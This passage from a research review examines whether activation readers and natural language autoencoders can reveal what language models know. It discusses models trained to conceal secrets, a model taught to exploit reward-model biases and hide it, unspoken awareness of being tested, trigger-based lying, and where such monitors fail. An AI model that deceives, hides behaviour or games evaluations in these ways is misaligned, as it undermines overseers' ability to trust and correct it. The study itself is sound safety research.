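The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the added part is always the same size as h. The oracle learns to answer questions about hidden instructions, as in LatentQA, and yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. It also learns to predict up to 20 words or word fragments before or after the passage that produced the activations, a task that requires no human labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only about a million examples and ten hours on one high-end processor.

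*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Transluce, describes a system that compresses a target model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second component receives only this list and answers questions about the target's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer describes an activation h in a few short passages of text. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation as a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores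 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Nothing in this objective requires readable English, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

| Reader | What it learns to do | Where the right answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Nothing new | No training |
| LatentQA | Answer questions about a hidden instruction | The instruction |
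| Activation oracle | The same, plus classifying texts and predicting nearby words | Instructions, human labels and the text itself |
| Predictive concept decoder | Predict the target's behaviour | What the target does |
| Natural language autoencoder | Describe an activation so that another model can rebuild it | The activation |

Like ELK's reporter, LatentQA readers and activation oracles train on questions that people can already answer. The autoencoder has no labels from which it could learn a human's mistaken beliefs, but its training rewards any description that helps the reconstructor, true or false.

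### Secrets planted on purpose

To grade a reader, researchers have to know what the target model knows, so they usually plant the knowledge themselves. Mallen and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). *MechELK* (2026) describes quirky models as fine-tuned to give incorrect answers while keeping their knowledge of the correct ones. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models' activations even when their output was wrong.

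Later tests used models trained to keep a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. The researchers could recover the word both with interpretability tools and without them.

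Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two more kinds of secret. One group of models acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it, and another follows encoded instructions without revealing them. For all three kinds of secret, the researchers got the best results by writing the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secret is", and letting the model finish it. These methods did not involve looking inside the model.

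Karvonen and colleagues then tried activation oracles on the same models. The oracles had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, but they named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best methods that don't use activations on two of the three kinds of secret. But an oracle that is wrong about a secret word about four times out of five would be a poor source of evidence, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

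One remedy for unreliable answers is to ask the same question repeatedly and ignore answers that vary. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), an oracle that read single activations in the Taboo game was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 19.4% of cases remained, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of them. A judge could use an oracle that usually gives no answer but is rarely wrong when it does. But repeated answers from one oracle are not independent, so consistently biased answers would pass this filter too.

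Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model with a more elaborate secret. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on made-up documents about an Oxford study said to have found 52 biases in the models that score AI answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent investigating the model could find the root cause of this behavior using a natural language autoencoder, even without access to the model's training data. The researchers had not seen an agent do this reliably with earlier tools.

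The autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the fictitious study. Two copies of one network would have the same advantage in a debate, but this makes it harder to tell whether the reader is reporting the other model's knowledge or its own. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea that the model was exploiting known ones. A reader's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

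### Reading or guessing

A reader can answer correctly without reporting any of the target's knowledge. It might recover the target's prompt from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge, a shortcut that researchers call text inversion. In the vault example, such a reader would reconstruct the footage and infer from it what had happened. A human simulator does almost the same thing, except that it gives the answer a human would infer from the footage.

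Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this shortcut in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They count information as privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their first test used six kinds of factual question from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. They compared readers given the target's activations with an ordinary copy of the same model given only the target's input text.

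| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Reader trained with LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave the readers no overall advantage on these questions. To test whether text inversion could explain the readers' scores, Li and colleagues trained one model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had another answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method answered 82% of the questions about currencies correctly, compared with 79% for the trained reader, and 76% of those about athletes' sports, compared with 84%. Text inversion could therefore explain most of the trained reader's success, although the experiment doesn't prove that the reader works this way.

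*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a later paper, supports the same conclusion. It compares readers trained on questions with readers trained only to reconstruct the source text. On a set of question-answering tasks, a text reconstructor first scored 0.411, below LatentQA's 0.516, but reached about 0.61 after further training. Tests on which a text reconstructor does this well provide little evidence of what a target knows beyond its input.

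Li and colleagues therefore built a test called PersonaQA, whose answers are not in the input. They invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on biographies of them. The reader received activations from the target as it processed a question about one of these people. In the first version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes of each name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes.

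| Version | Trained reader, country | Text only, country |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled attributes | 3% | 2% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The reader no longer succeeded once the name stopped revealing the answer. With shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned, so it was mostly reporting what it would have guessed from the name.

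Li and colleagues then trained the reader on the invented people and attached it to a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful reader should have found nothing about these people in the target's activations. Instead, this one gave the country from its own training data 12% of the time and the food 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so the 12% may be chance, but the 45% probably isn't. In a debate, a debater with this fault who knew about a theft might read its own knowledge into the activations of an opponent who was honestly mistaken, and accuse that opponent of lying.

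### Facts the reader could not have known

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. They trained target models on facts about 100 invented people, then asked activation oracles about each person's attributes, with only the person's name in the target's prompt. The oracles had been trained on the original models, so they could learn the facts only from the activations. On open-source models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference there.

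These scores are low, but the activations may not contain much more information. The targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. On a related dataset, Li and colleagues found that even a linear probe reached only 25%. The two groups' results are therefore compatible. A reader can sometimes pass on a fact that is neither in the prompt nor in its own weights, but high scores on older tests are weak evidence of how often it does so.

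Bauer and colleagues tried to train this ability directly. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also built tests designed to resist text inversion, scored so that chance is 0. Their changes to the training raised an oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions contributed more than any other single change.

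The number of activations an oracle sees also matters. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning and start again. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it saw only the last activation and 2.10 when it saw the last 50. The second score was slightly better than the same model achieved from the text alone. They add that in many settings, people can learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

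They also found that a reader may detect more than its answers show. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "no". But it leaned less strongly towards "no" when the right answer was "yes". Given one case of each kind, comparing the strength of its leaning would correctly tell them apart 83% of the time. A judge who sees only the answer "no" can't use this information. Researchers could convert the leaning into a reliable probability, but they would need cases with known answers to do so.

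### Reading a different kind of model

The oracles above read models of their own kind, which corresponds to a debate between copies. If the debaters were different networks, their activations would differ in format as well as in content. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read a Llama model's activations, and it answered between 0% and 20% of factual questions correctly, depending on the type of question. A Llama model reading the same activations answered between 41% and 84% correctly.

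Newer methods have narrowed this gap. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a reader that several model families can share, because a small adapter converts each target model's activations into a form the reader can use. This shared reader remains competitive with models that read their own activations. The text reconstructor that scored about 0.61 was a Qwen model reading Llama activations, and it slightly outperformed a Llama model trained the same way. But *Split Personality Training* cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

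Debaters from different developers might therefore be able to inspect each other if someone first trained the adapters. They would also know different things, which would make some forms of guessing easier to detect.

### What a fair control looks like

A reader's success rate on cases where the target has the knowledge means little unless the judge also knows how the reader behaves when the target lacks it and everything else is the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader reports a theft in 60% of cases where the predictor represents one, and in 50% of cases with the same footage where the predictor represents no theft. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and a judge who was 95% sure that the diamond was safe should still be 94% sure after hearing the report. If the second figure were 2%, the ratio would be 30, and the judge's confidence should fall to about 39%.

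Several studies contain parts of such a control.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question with the target's text and no activations | The answer was available from the prompt |
| Give the reader activations from an unrelated task | The reader gives the same answer whatever it reads |
| Use a target that never learned the fact | The reader is reporting its own knowledge |
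| Keep the target's reply the same and vary its hidden knowledge | The reader is reacting to the wording of the reply |
| Offer the possible answers in both orders | The reader favours whichever option it saw last |

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the second of these. The researchers give a model a hidden concept, then ask it a question such as "What is 15 times 27?" If an oracle can still name the concept from the activations, it is probably guessing or making up its answer. In another condition, the model's reply is a fixed text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then repeats the question with the options reversed.

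Li and colleagues suggest a control that may be the most useful one for debate. Researchers would collect inputs to which the reader and the target, working separately, give different answers. If the reader changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reporting the target's knowledge. Such inputs would be hard to find for identical copies, which usually agree, but the researchers could give one copy a fact that the other lacks.

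Who chooses the question also matters in a debate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple wording changes moved the scores of their question-answering readers by about ten percentage points in either direction. A debater free to try many wordings could show the judge only the answer that helped its case. The judge could fix the wording in advance, or require a reader that describes activations without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give unprompted descriptions more weight because a question can suggest a plausible answer for the reader to guess.

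### Leads and readings

Natural language autoencoders have already produced something close to a checkable pointer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a user who had written only in English. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had begun treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Anyone could check those examples without trusting the autoencoder's descriptions.

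The descriptions contain many false statements. When the researchers compared the descriptions with the text that the target model had been processing, broad themes were right more often than specific details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might identify the correct dynasty but name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But these checks cover only claims about the input, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

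The computation required also limits the search for leads. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for every activation, so applying it to a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A debater would have to choose which parts of its opponent's computation to examine and could miss the important one.

Often there is no equivalent of the faulty training data to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any point referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It was aware in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 it never mentioned being tested.

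The researchers could not rely on the model to tell them whether it suspected a test, so they changed conditions that ought to affect its suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic either reduced how often the descriptions mentioned tests or made no difference. Pushing the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing raised or lowered how often they did so, as expected. The researchers conclude that the autoencoder can detect unspoken awareness of being evaluated, but not how strongly the model believes it is being evaluated.

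Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the same results would appear if the activations represented only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. More broadly, they argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

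Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that intervene on the network. In one earlier experiment, researchers had a model work out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced a feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests. They edited a description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the target. Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

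A judge could repeat such an intervention on trusted software. This would support a claim about meaning much better than a description alone, at least when the claim predicts a specific change that rival interpretations don't. "Sacramento" is a good test because few other interpretations of the feature would predict that answer. In another experiment, a model had read that even numbers would earn a reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of the model, it gave more odd numbers. They took this as evidence about the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same thing would happen if the activations merely represented the instructions, so the intervention doesn't establish what the activations mean.

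### A true account and a near miss

In a debate about activations, the judge has to choose between two accounts of the same internal state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests a version of this choice on one publicly released autoencoder. The experiment treats the verbalizer's description as the true account and has another model change one claim in it, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor turns both accounts into vectors, and the account whose vector is closer to the real activation wins.

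When the rival was a description of a different conversation, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When the rival differed in only one claim, the true account won 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations, only about one and a half standard errors above chance (the standard error was 6.7 points). The test also favours the autoencoder, because the comparison uses the real activation, which a human judge couldn't interpret. Denamganaï suggests that the cause is the training, which rewards descriptions for allowing reconstruction but never for ruling out a close alternative.

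The result is preliminary because it comes from a draft about a single autoencoder. It also depends on the assumption that the original description was true. If the claim that the other model altered was already false, both accounts were wrong and there was no reason for either to win, which would pull the score towards 50%. In a different test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

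The two debaters' accounts of the theft-or-glare feature also differ in a single claim. If the autoencoder's reconstructor can barely distinguish such accounts, the judge can't expect to use the autoencoder to decide between them.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended natural language autoencoders to use several layers and positions at once and to make fewer false claims. This improved results on tests of latent knowledge, among others. They also found that long training can make an autoencoder worse at some of the auditing tasks it is meant for. A reader can also become less reliable if developers use its output as a training signal for the target.

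Denamganaï explicitly connects the experiment to ELK, because a researcher who labels an account of an activation as true or false has to solve ELK or assume that someone has. He avoids the problem by testing only claims that the conversation settles. But when a monitor also has the transcript, the activations can help it only with claims that the transcript leaves open. His experiment therefore does not test the claims for which a judge would most want a model that reads activations.

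### Lies in human terms

Researchers can get around this difficulty by planting the answer in the model themselves, which lets them grade claims that the transcript doesn't settle. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, applies this idea to lying. It contains lies and honest replies from four open-weight models in seven settings, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two of the settings in detail. In one, researchers fine-tuned models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name or a time in the afternoon. In the other, a system prompt instructs the model either to be honest or to deceive.

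Both settings allow the kind of shortcut that Li and colleagues found. The instruction to deceive is part of the prompt, so a detector could recover it from the activations and flag every reply that comes after it. Such a detector would appear to detect lies but might fail when a model lied without being instructed to. A detector that learned to recognise male first names would have the same weakness. To rule out these shortcuts, a test would need honest replies given after the same instruction or trigger, and lies told without either.

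Even a detector that passed such a test would have detected only things people already have words for. Quirky models hide answers to ordinary factual questions, and the secrets in the Taboo game are words such as "gold" and "moon", which were already in the reader model's vocabulary. Karvonen and colleagues add that their target models are simplified, since each differs from an ordinary model in one narrow respect, whereas real training changes many things at once.

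Among these experiments, Li and colleagues' invented attributes perhaps come closest to ontology mismatch. The target had learned about foods and countries that the reader had never encountered, and the reader named none of them correctly. Teaching the reader the new names raised its scores, but it then also used those names when reading a target that had never learned them. Even this mismatch was mild, because an invented food is still a food, and the researchers could explain it to anyone in a sentence.

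A predictor's concepts might be much harder to translate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might store some information in a form it cannot put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations. The researchers don't know how common this is, and it did not obviously limit their audits.

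Experiments with planted secrets can't answer this question, because researchers have to write the secret down before training the target on it. In the Game of Life, they could plant the knowledge that a certain block contains a glider and check whether a reader reports it, but only because they already know which five cells make a glider. If the predictor used a pattern that nobody had named, they would have nothing to check the reader's translation against.
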